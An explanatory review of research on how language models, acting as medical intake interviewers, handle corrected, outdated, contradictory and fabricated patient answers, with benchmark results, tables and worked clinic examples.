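A correction can also affect more than one field. Suppose the model worked out from "five months" that the baby was due in about four months and put that in a note. If the caller then corrects the answer to six months and the model changes only that field, the note will be wrong.

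The clinic can test for these problems by scripting calls in which the caller corrects herself at different points, with and without a clear cue, and counting how often the old value appears in the record. The test also needs calls in which a second number is not a correction, such as when the caller says her sister is six months pregnant. Otherwise, a model that always records the last number it reads would pass.

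### Memory across calls

Suppose the caller rings again a month later. She is now seven months pregnant. The "six" in her record was correct when she gave it, and nobody has replaced it, but it is now out of date. The model won't have the first transcript unless the software supplies it. Some software instead uses a memory system, which saves facts from earlier conversations as short notes and gives the model those that seem relevant.

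*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested six setups of memory systems on long, artificially generated conversations with 20 imaginary users. In one conversation, a user's health improves from "Below Normal" to "Good", and the user then says it has worsened to "Poor". A system that keeps "Good" has failed to update. Earlier tests mostly checked only the final answers, which doesn't reveal where an error began. *HaluMem* scored three stages separately: saving a fact, updating it and answering questions about it.

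| System | Facts saved | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

When an update failed, the system had almost always missed it rather than written a wrong new value. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first stage, because a system can't update a fact it never saved. The comparison between products needs some caution because several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS.

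Systems that save more facts can also save more false ones. The researchers had the assistant mention false details that the user never confirmed, much as an interviewer model can put false details into a question. MemOS ignored only 45% of them, whereas Memobase, which saved the fewest facts, ignored 81%.

### Facts that go out of date without a correction

The memory systems in *HaluMem* had a new value to save, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where new information only implies that an old fact no longer holds. For example, a user says that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant should infer it and not suggest a bike route.

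Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and buried the two statements in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half the scenarios, both statements concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the others, a change in one thing affected another, as with the leg and the cycling. For each scenario, they asked the model three kinds of question:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same thing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | GPT-5.4, same thing | GPT-5.4, knock-on effect |
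|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing models, at 55.2% overall. It usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but accepted the same fact when a request presupposed it. Presuppositions like this misled the models, and they can also mislead people when a model's question contains them.

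The memory system LightMem found the old entry affected by a new statement in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that checks whether each affected fact is still valid before saving the new one. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It resisted outdated assumptions about three-quarters of the time, but scored only 32% and 43% on ordinary requests such as the one about the commute.

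Every scenario in *STALE* contains a fact that has gone out of date, so the scores don't measure how often a model would discard a fact that is still true. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user has moved. The user could just as well be on holiday, so an interviewer model should ask whether they have moved.

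In the clinic's second call, it is safest to start by asking the patient how many months pregnant she is. "You're six months pregnant, is that right?" would be a leading question based on an outdated record. If the record includes the date of each answer, the software can tell which fields to ask about again.

The medicines field is harder, because the caller never replaced one answer with another. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) tested updates and contradictions separately in *Beyond a Million Tokens*. They generated 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens and asked 20 questions about each, including two on facts the user had updated and two on conflicting statements. For contradictions, the model had to detect the conflict and reconcile the statements.

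Four models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions using the conversation itself, retrieved excerpts or a memory system the researchers had designed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for updated facts ranged from 0.05 to 0.45. For contradictions, no model scored above 0.053 with any method or conversation length. These models are now old and were fairly small even then, but the gap suggests that a model's ability to use a corrected answer is a poor guide to whether it will notice that "no medicines" and "blood-pressure tablets" conflict.

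## Whether models notice when a person's answers conflict

When the clinic's caller mentions her blood-pressure tablets, she doesn't indicate that she is correcting her earlier answer about medicines. To fill in the medicines field correctly, the interviewer model has to notice the conflict and ask her about it before the call ends.

### Why honest people give conflicting answers

The caller probably took the question to mean medicines she is taking now, since she has no reason to mislead the clinic. Many questions leave the time frame open like this. Someone who gave up smoking last week may say "I don't smoke" and later mention the cigarettes she had ten days ago.

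People also disagree about what a word covers. Some don't think of an inhaler, vitamins or the contraceptive pill as medicine, so they answer "none" when asked what medicines they take, then mention one later.

Memory is a third cause. A caller asked about her medicines may forget tablets she has finished, then remember them when explaining her trip to the pharmacy. People also estimate what they can't remember exactly, and two estimates of the same thing can differ. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates hospital patients with poor, partial or accurate memory of their medical history. The memory level affects whether a patient admits to being unsure or gives an approximate answer, which may contradict an earlier one without the patient realising it.

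Some pairs of answers only look contradictory. When Zhang and colleagues score the consistency of their simulated patients, they don't count compatible extra detail as a contradiction or "I'm not sure" as a claim.

### What a good interviewer does

A competent human interviewer asks about the conflict without implying that the person lied or suggesting which answer is right. In the clinic call, a good question would be "You mentioned blood-pressure tablets. When did you last take one?" It repeats only what the caller said, and her answer gives the date needed to decide whether the tablets belong in the field. "So do you take medicines or not?" would sound like an accusation, and she could truthfully answer "no" again.

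Explaining why a question is being repeated also helps, since the person may otherwise think that nobody was listening. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of models in online medical consultations, penalises redundant questions, but its rules take into account whether the doctor gave a reason for asking again, such as wanting to confirm an answer.

### Contradictions in medical consultations

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask about conflicting answers. Its benchmark, CPB-Bench, consists of dialogues from medical consultations in which patients contradict themselves, make a false medical claim, diagnose themselves or resist care. The March 2026 version contains 692 dialogues in English and Chinese and gives detailed results. The conference abstract mentions 855 dialogues but doesn't give detailed results.

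The English dialogues are role-played consultations, and the Chinese ones come from real online consultations. GPT-4o searched them for difficult moments, and human annotators decided which to include. In the test, each dialogue stops just after the patient's difficult statement, and the model writes the doctor's next reply.

A contradiction here means two or more incompatible statements about the same medical fact. The model fails if it "uses contradictory patient information without resolving the inconsistency". The March version has 91 contradiction cases. Llama 3.1 8B failed 24 (26%), GPT-5 failed 2 (2%), and the other models were in between.

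GPT-5's result is encouraging, but models rarely returned to a problem they had missed. Li and colleagues let conversations continue after a failure, with a language model playing the patient based on the original transcript. Across all four behaviours, the models corrected only 4 of 189 failures in later turns. So if an interviewer model doesn't ask about a conflict straight away, it probably never will. In the clinic call, it has only one chance to ask, because the caller mentions her tablets in her last answer.

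### The millet porridge

In one of the Chinese cases, an ordinary answer contains a contradiction. A doctor asks a parent whether the baby has had any new complementary foods (foods given alongside milk) in the past couple of days. The parent replies (in translation), "We added a little millet porridge, nothing else. We haven't added any complementary foods."

The doctor counts porridge as a complementary food, so the two sentences conflict. But the parent may well think the term means proper meals and doesn't cover a little thin porridge. In that case, the parent has described the baby's diet accurately and only misunderstood the term.

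If a model accepts the last sentence, it will look for another cause of the baby's symptoms. If it accepts the first, it may assume that the family has begun weaning, when the baby may have had only two spoonfuls of porridge. Asking when the baby first had porridge, and how much, would resolve the conflict without using the term that caused the confusion.

### Edited dialogues

Li and colleagues based a stress test on the porridge exchange. GPT-5.2 generated pairs of incompatible statements about a baby, such as "The baby has not vomited" and "The baby vomits frequently". A model then edited real paediatric dialogues so that the parent made both statements in the final turn.

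The paper lists 50 pairs and reports results for both orders, but it doesn't print the number of dialogues behind each result. The conference abstract mentions 50 added examples. If every model saw each pair once in each order, the figures below are failures out of 50:

| Model | Healthy first, then ill | Ill first, then healthy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 31 |
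| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 30 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 15 |

On that assumption, GPT-5 failed about 24% of the edited dialogues, compared with 2% of the natural contradictions.

Human annotators also sorted the ten tested models' 497 failures by type. In 339 (68%), the model adopted one of the two statements without asking. In 130 it ignored the contradiction, and in 28 it tried to accommodate both statements without checking either.

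When models picked one of the parent's two conflicting statements, they seemed to favour the more worrying one, not simply the later one. They chose the illness in 175 of 196 cases when the parent mentioned it second. When the parent said second that the baby was well, they still chose the illness slightly more often than not, in 80 of 143 cases. That caution is sensible in a doctor, but a record must also show that the parent denied the symptom.

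Some of these failures are debatable. A parent who says the baby has had no fever, and then says the baby has had one most nights, could be correcting herself. Elsewhere, the paper implies that following the later statement can be acceptable, because it describes one kind of failure as neither following the patient's most recent statement nor seeking clarification. The statements in one of the 50 pairs, "normal bowel movements" and "frequent loose stools today", could both be true if the first describes a usual day.

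The counts may also be too low, because the annotators checked only the replies that GPT-4o had marked as failures. Any failure that GPT-4o missed is not in the table.

The clinic's caller says "none" before mentioning the tablets, which resembles the order in the middle column, so a model that picks one answer would probably record the tablets. That is better than recording "none", but the clinic might assume she is still taking them, when she has not taken any since Monday.

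### Numbers that conflict with the patient's own description

A second stress test uses a different kind of conflict. In the original dialogue, a doctor asks a patient with diabetes about their blood sugar, and the patient says both that it has been under control and that "it's eight hundred". A reading of 800 mg/dL is far above the normal range, so either the number is wrong or the diabetes is not under control.

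Li and colleagues replaced the reading with 50 other abnormal values: 23 risky, 22 life-threatening and 5 clinically impossible. A model failed if it neither questioned the value nor challenged the patient's belief that all was well. Llama 3.3 70B failed 35 times, GPT-4 31 times and GPT-4o-mini 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 9 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice. The results don't include GPT-5.

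In most failures, the model either reassured the patient that the value was fine or moved on without mentioning it. GPT-4 failed on all five impossible values, including one that meant the heart pumped out no blood. An interviewer model that behaves this way would record a mistyped or misheard number that the patient could have corrected in a few seconds.

### Telling the model to look for problems

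The obvious remedy is to tell the model to watch for contradictions. Li and colleagues tried four ways of changing the prompt:

- **Step by step:** the model reasons about how the doctor should respond before replying.
- **Direct instruction:** the prompt describes the four difficult behaviours and how to handle each. For contradictions, the model should identify the inconsistency and ask about it before relying on the information.
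- **Assess first:** the model analyses the patient's latest message for anything that needs attention, then replies.
- **Review the draft:** the model writes a reply, checks it for problems and revises it if necessary.

They also ran each prompt on 352 normal cases, in which the patient did none of these things, and counted unnecessary corrections. Each cell in the table shows failures in the 692 difficult cases, followed by unnecessary corrections in the 352 normal ones.

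| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Direct instruction | Assess first | Review the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 / 2 | 15 / 4 | 3 / 25 | 6 / 15 | 11 / 22 |
| DeepSeek chat | 10 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 2 / 58 | 7 / 39 | 12 / 16 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 9 / 4 | 13 / 6 | 2 / 31 | 5 / 34 | 10 / 10 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 12 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 8 / 10 | 23 / 2 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 12 / 5 | 25 / 3 | 2 / 54 | 8 / 22 | 16 / 8 |
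| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 / 2 | 34 / 5 | 8 / 23 | 8 / 56 | 30 / 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 4 | 74 / 16 | 29 / 141 | 25 / 114 | 38 / 31 |

The direct instruction removed most failures for every model here except Qwen3 with reasoning off, but it also led every model to correct patients who had done nothing wrong. GPT-4's failures fell from 30 to 1, but its unnecessary corrections rose from 3 to 45, or about 13% of the normal cases. Llama 3.1 8B made unnecessary corrections in 40% of the normal cases. Step-by-step reasoning helped little except with Llama 3.1 8B, and it doubled the failures of both versions of Qwen3.

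Whether the direct instruction is worth using in an interview depends on how often respondents contradict themselves. If few do, most of the model's challenges will go to people whose answers were consistent.

Li and colleagues say that this instruction is unlikely to generalise because the developer has to know which type of failure to expect. But the prompt in their paper lists all four behaviours without specifying which one is present, and a clinic could use the line about contradictions unchanged. The unnecessary corrections seem to be the bigger obstacle.

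The size of that obstacle is hard to judge because the figures combine all four behaviours. An unnecessary correction could be a false claim that the patient had contradicted herself or an unneeded warning against self-diagnosis. An interviewer model given only the line about contradictions might raise fewer false alarms.

The scoring is also rough. GPT-4o did all of it, and people who checked a selection of its labels agreed with 77.89% of them. GPT-4o counted 30 failures by GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt, but human annotators confirmed only 22. Differences of a few cases in the table therefore mean little, though the jump from 3 to 45 is too big to dismiss.

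### Detecting a conflict without mentioning it

Models may fail to ask about a conflict even when they can detect it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested detecting and asking separately, using conflicting instructions instead of conflicting facts. One instruction asked for an email with both exactly five sentences and at least ten.

When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved an F1 score of 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Answering "yes" every time would score about 67%. When asked only to carry out the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it chose a solution and said so. GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts.

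People who give a model instructions want a finished text, so the model may be more likely to continue despite a contradiction than it would be in an interview. But an interviewer model also has a competing task, which is to complete the form. Even if a model can spot contradictions in transcripts, a developer can't assume that it will raise them with a caller.

Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were also harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were the same kind, such as two limits on length, and 74.6% when they were different kinds. The clinic call may be difficult for a similar reason, since the caller mentions her tablets while explaining when the clinic can ring her.

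### Newer models and longer histories

CPB-Bench was published in March 2026, and its strongest models date from 2025. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on tasks outside medicine. The researchers scattered related facts about a user across many invented conversations, then set a task that depended on them, such as planning a renovation. Some facts conflicted, and the model was supposed to recognise this and deal with the uncertainty.

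Even when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the relevant conversations, it handled only 68.7% of the contradictory cases correctly, compared with 94.6% of cases where the facts were similar but applied to different times or situations. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 41.6% and 89.8% on the same two kinds of cases. The researchers had instructed both models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification.

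The contradictory score may be a little harsh. In the paper's example, a user called Bonita wants a Japanese minimalist flat, and in a later conversation she "no longer wants" that and prefers a maximalist vintage style. The model is supposed to ask which style she wants, but "no longer" signals that she has changed her mind, and a person helping her would reasonably plan a vintage flat.

Wang and colleagues also compared this explicit prompt with a more general one on 141 questions, 36 of them about contradictions. The explicit prompt raised GPT-5.4's score on contradictions from 23 to 29 out of 36, with no loss on the other questions. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 3 to 12, but its accuracy at combining compatible facts fell from 75.8% to 57.6%. The unnecessary corrections in CPB-Bench may therefore be partly a weakness of older models, although 36 questions are too few to be sure.

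Tavakoli and colleagues reported near-zero scores for contradictions in very long conversations, but their marking was demanding. One question was whether someone called Pamela had ever helped with vendors at the user's events. For full marks, a model had to state that the record was contradictory, cite both the earlier claim and the user's correction, and say which was right. A model that gave only the right answer would have lost most of the marks.

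*Context as an Environment* (2026) describes an agent that got full marks on this question. It searched the conversation for statements that Pamela had helped, then for statements that she hadn't, and finally checked that the user had not changed the story again. The paper presents this single example as a success, so the example shows that the task is possible but not how often the agent succeeds.

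### Models that ask too often

A model can score well on contradictory replies just by asking a lot of questions. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models short conversations in which a simulated user had made an unclear request and then replied to a clarifying question. The model had to decide whether to answer or ask another question. It usually needed to ask again if the user's reply was contradictory, but could answer if the reply was precise.

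| Model | Correct decisions, contradictory users | Correct decisions, precise users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4% | 96.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score very well in the first column, but the second suggests that they often asked again whether or not the user had been clear. Qwen2.5 7B mostly answered without asking. The score also measures only whether a model asked, so a question about something other than the contradiction would still count as correct.

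One of the paper's examples of a contradictory reply is "It's urgent. No rush actually." The word "actually" marks a correction, so asking the person about the conflict would be a false alarm.

Simulated respondents can distort such tests in the other direction, by failing to contradict themselves when they should. *MedDialBench* (2026), which examines how difficult patients affect a model's diagnoses, tested four models as the patient. Each was scripted to show nine behaviours, such as hiding night sweats at first or contradicting itself about when something happened. On two pilot cases, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine and GPT-5.1 only two. If a clinic tested its interviewer model on callers played by GPT-5.1, the interviewer could appear to handle contradictions well only because it met hardly any.

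## How false and conflicting answers change the conclusion

An error in a record matters most when it leads someone to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a nurse uses the record of the clinic call to decide how soon to see the caller. Headaches would be important because they can be a warning sign in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. If the caller has headaches but doesn't mention them, one more question might bring them out, but if she reports headaches she doesn't have, asking again will probably get the same answer.

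Researchers have mostly studied the effect of such errors on diagnosis, because each case has a correct answer.

### Ten kinds of difficult patient

*MedDialBench* compares how much different kinds of difficult patient behaviour lower a model's diagnostic accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 plays the scripted patients. The researchers began with 107 cases from practical medical exams, and GPT-5.2 turned each case into 8 to 16 facts that the patient could report, such as when a symptom began. The researchers kept the 85 cases that at least one tested model diagnosed correctly when the patient cooperated.

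GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each played the doctor. They could ask questions for up to 20 turns before naming a diagnosis, which a judge model compared with the correct one. Each model saw all 85 patients in 17 versions: one cooperative, ten with a single difficult behaviour and six with two difficult behaviours at once. This produced 7,225 dialogues.

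With cooperative patients, the models were right in 78.8% of cases on average. The table shows how many percentage points each behaviour added or took away.

| Aspect of behaviour | Milder version | Change | Stronger version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | vague | +0.7 | incoherent | +2.4 |
| Understanding of the illness | partial | −5.9 | complete denial | −10.3 |
| Truthfulness | occasional contradictions | −3.1 | fabricating symptoms | −22.4 |
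| Openness | reluctant | −2.8 | withholding information | −9.9 |
| Attitude | impatient | −6.6 | dominant | −8.2 |

Fabrication was the only behaviour that significantly lowered the accuracy of all five models. (Here the patient does the inventing, whereas a fabricated value in a record comes from the model.)

Occasional contradictions did not significantly change any model's accuracy. A change of 3.1 points is small in this test, since a single case accounts for 1.2 points, and accuracy rose when patients were incoherent. But contradictions can still introduce errors into a record. A doctor may reach the right diagnosis without knowing whether a cough began on Monday or Wednesday, but if the record has a field for the date, one of the two answers will be wrong.

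### Whether more questions would help

Even with cooperative patients, the models uncovered only about 76% of the listed facts. That share fell by about 8 percentage points when patients withheld information and by 6 points when they fabricated symptoms, although fabrication reduced accuracy more than twice as much as withholding did.

The researchers infer that missing and false information do harm in different ways. A doctor who lacks facts can still reason correctly from the rest, and more questions can recover what the patient held back. One simulated patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood doesn't clot properly, hid bruising, swollen joints and a family history. The models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given what they knew. When a patient invents symptoms, the doctor has most of the true facts but also has false information that suggests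 a different diagnosis, so the researchers expect further questions to help little.

Some evidence suggests that asking questions recovers missing facts. When patients both withheld information and tried to dominate the conversation, the share of facts uncovered fell by 0.164 to 0.179 for the models that asked few questions and by 0.117 to 0.141 for those that asked many.

The evidence that asking questions can't make up for false information is weaker. The researchers report that false information misled the models in 22% to 32% of cases however many questions they asked, but two judge models agreed only moderately on when this had happened. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which asked the most questions, also lost less accuracy under fabrication (19 and 20 points) than Claude and Gemini, which asked the fewest (22 and 31 points). The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the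 extra questions helped. A better test would vary the number of questions within a single model.

One case suggests that which questions a model asks can matter more than how many. The patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. In a version that combined fabrication with denial, the patient invented a pounding headache, neck pain and diarrhoea. Fever, headache and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, and four of the five models diagnosed it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which never asked about medicines. Claude did ask, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right.

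Claude's question uncovered a true fact that pointed to the right illness, though it didn't expose the invented symptoms. Claude usually asked the fewest questions of the five models, and GPT-5.4 asked nearly twice as many, so the number of questions doesn't explain the result. A form with a medicines field helps here because the interviewer model has to ask about medicines whatever its working diagnosis is.

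This is a single case, and Claude diagnosed only 36.5% of cases correctly when patients combined these two behaviours. The question worked only because the patient told the truth about haloperidol. If the patient had lied about that too, the model would have needed a source outside the conversation, such as the health records or laboratory results that the researchers recommend checking.

### When two behaviours combine

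The researchers also asked whether two behaviours make each other worse. Take patients who both fabricate and withhold. Fabrication alone left the models with 56.5/78.8 = 71.7% of their original accuracy, and withholding alone left them with 68.9/78.8 = 87.4%. If the two effects were independent, the combination should leave an accuracy of 0.717 × 0.874 × 78.8 = 49.4%. The models actually scored 40.2%. Dividing the observed accuracy by the expected accuracy gives

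$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{both}} \times \text{Acc}_{\text{cooperative}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{fabricating}} \times \text{Acc}_{\text{withholding}}} = \frac{40.2 \times 78.8}{56.5 \times 68.9} = 0.81.$$

A value of 1 means the two effects are independent, and a value below 1 means they do more damage together than the separate results predict. Adding the losses also shows this, since the separate losses of 22.4 and 9.9 points total 32.3, but the models lost 38.6 points when the two were combined.

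The ratio was also low when patients combined fabrication with incoherent speech (0.70) or denial (0.78). For the three pairs without fabrication, it was between 0.97 and 1.09.

The results for individual models differ widely from these averages. For fabrication with withholding, the ratio calculated from the published accuracies is 0.60 for Claude but 1.04 for Gemini. Gemini therefore showed no extra damage from this combination, although the paper describes the ratios for pairs with fabrication as consistently below 1.

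### What the benchmark calls fabricating

The label "fabricating" covers denials and changed answers as well as invented symptoms. An appendix describes the fabricating script for a 59-year-old man with positional vertigo, which causes brief dizziness when he moves his head. He denies vomiting and later admits it. He also says the episode lasted 10 to 15 minutes but later agrees it was closer to three, and says he still feels "a little off" before saying he is back to normal.

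None of these is an invented symptom. They are contradictions about real facts, and the true answer comes second each time. All five models diagnosed the case correctly under this script. (The main text gives a different account, in which the same patient invents slurred speech and blurred vision.)

The 22.4-point loss is therefore an average over scripts that contain inventions and at least one that contains only contradictions. If contradictory scripts are generally this easy to deal with, pure invention must cause a loss of more than 22.4 points. We can't tell how much more without sorting all 85 scripts.

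When the vertigo patient withheld information as well, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. He no longer volunteered that the episode had lasted three minutes, so nothing corrected the answer "10 to 15 minutes". A contradiction at least leaves the true answer in the transcript. Similarly, if the clinic's caller had not mentioned the pharmacy, "none" under medicines would have looked correct.

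Qwen was the only model to get the combined version right. It asked whether the dizziness had started immediately after a change of head position, such as rolling over in bed. It then ran a positional test in the chat, and the test reproduced the vertigo. The benchmark is supposed to exclude physical examinations, so the simulated patient presumably made up the result.

### Limits of a simulated patient

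The lack of real tests probably makes false information look more harmful than it would be in a hospital, where doctors can examine a patient they suspect of having meningitis. But an interviewer model on the phone normally works without tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 played every patient, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared people with 17 other models on symptom questionnaires. The answers of two real respondents with the same total score differed 1.5 to 11 times as much as those on two questionnaires that the same model filled in as a patient.

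In one of the study's datasets, researchers had told 39 uninjured students to feign an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" about as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. When told to fake, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total score and their share of "extremely" answers, whereas people did not raise their totals. So a simulated patient that fabricates symptoms may exaggerate in ways a person would not, and the 22.4-point loss may not apply to real interviews.

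Simulated patients can also add unintended false information. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) found invented symptoms in 24.2% of responses when replies were not checked. Checking each reply against the patient's record cut this to 6.7%. In *MedDialBench*, a judge model found no unscripted difficult behaviour in a sample of 100 dialogues, so the problem may be smaller there.

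With these checks in place, Mansouri and colleagues had seven open-weight models diagnose patients who stayed mostly truthful but were forgetful, rambling, anxious or embarrassed. Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 points, much more than *MedDialBench* found for unclear speech, probably because the models were older and each patient had two such problems at once, sometimes including withheld facts. In 38.2% of the failures, the model had not asked what an everyday expression such as "sugar problems" meant. Unclear or incomplete answers are therefore a serious danger as well as false ones, and one more question could have prevented some of these failures.

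### Real people and the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%

The best-known figures on this subject come from a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Participants then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they thought relevant.

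*MedDialBench* cites the trial as showing that the accuracy of language models drops from 94.9% to 34.5% when they talk to people. But the two figures measure different things:

- **94.9%** is how often the models named at least one relevant condition when they received the complete scenario and answered the questions themselves, averaged over the three models. Four doctors had drawn up the list of relevant conditions.
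- **34.5%** is an upper limit on how often participants named at least one relevant condition in their own final answers, after chatting with a model.

The 34.5% figure describes the participants' conclusions, not the models'. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of the chats, depending on the model. On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points from the complete scenario to the chat, and by at least 34 more from the chat to the participant's answer. Only the first drop resembles a failure of elicitation. The second arose because participants often didn't adopt a correct suggestion, which might have been one of several.

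Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the chats. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant later added symptoms, sometimes because the model asked. This suggests that missing information was common, but the trial did not measure how much of what participants said was false. The models dated from 2024 and were not instructed to conduct an interview.

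In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4o played the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict real people's scores on the same scenarios. This is another reason to be cautious about the size of the effects in *MedDialBench*.

Models do better with real people when they lead the interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the questioning versions included that diagnosis in their top five suggestions more often, with accuracy 27.57% higher on average. A set list of medical questions worked about as well as questions the model chose itself.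 The trial is evidence from real patients that questions recover missing information, but it didn't test whether they can correct false information.

In another study with real patients, Google's system AMIE interviewed people before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. Before giving its assessment, it summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses for 98 patients with the diagnoses in their charts eight weeks later. AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75% and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 90%. These percentages measure the accuracy of the model's own list, so they aren't directly comparable with the 34.5%, but they show that the figure needn't be low when models talk to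 patients.

### Patients who favour a particular diagnosis

A patient can also steer a model towards the wrong conclusion by stressing some facts over others, without hiding or inventing any. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 1,273 multiple-choice questions based on medical licensing exams. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, usually the most plausible, and stressed the facts that fitted it. The patient still mentioned the contrary facts, but with less emphasis.

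After three rounds of conversation, the interviewer model chose one of four answers. In a second set-up, the reasoning model o1-mini read the transcript and chose the answer instead.

| Interviewer model | Answers itself, neutral patient | Answers itself, biased patient | o1-mini answers, neutral patient | o1-mini answers, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
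| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

When the interviewer models answered for themselves, the patient's belief lowered their scores by between 7 and 39 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected by chance. That comparison slightly favors their argument, because a model that ignored the patient would also choose the most plausible wrong answer more often than the other two.

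Changing the prompt helped only modestly. The most reliable instruction was to consider all relevant medical aspects, which raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias lowered accuracy in two of the six.

Zuo and colleagues report that handing the decision to o1-mini recovered around 90% or more of the lost accuracy for every interviewer except GPT-4o. Much of this recovery comes from o1-mini being better at the exam, since it also scored higher with neutral patients. It still scored 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with biased patients than with neutral ones.

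The interview seems to have contributed to that loss. When o1-mini also conducted the interviews, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. With biased patients, it did 12 points worse when it read GPT-4o's interviews than when it asked the questions itself. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the interviewers' replies reinforced the patient's belief, and that the resulting transcript misled the model that read it next.

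The simulated patients held unusually firm beliefs and used textbook medical terms, so real patients may influence the models less. The models are also old, but in the more recent study by Manoranjan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still sometimes adopted a diagnosis that the patient insisted on.

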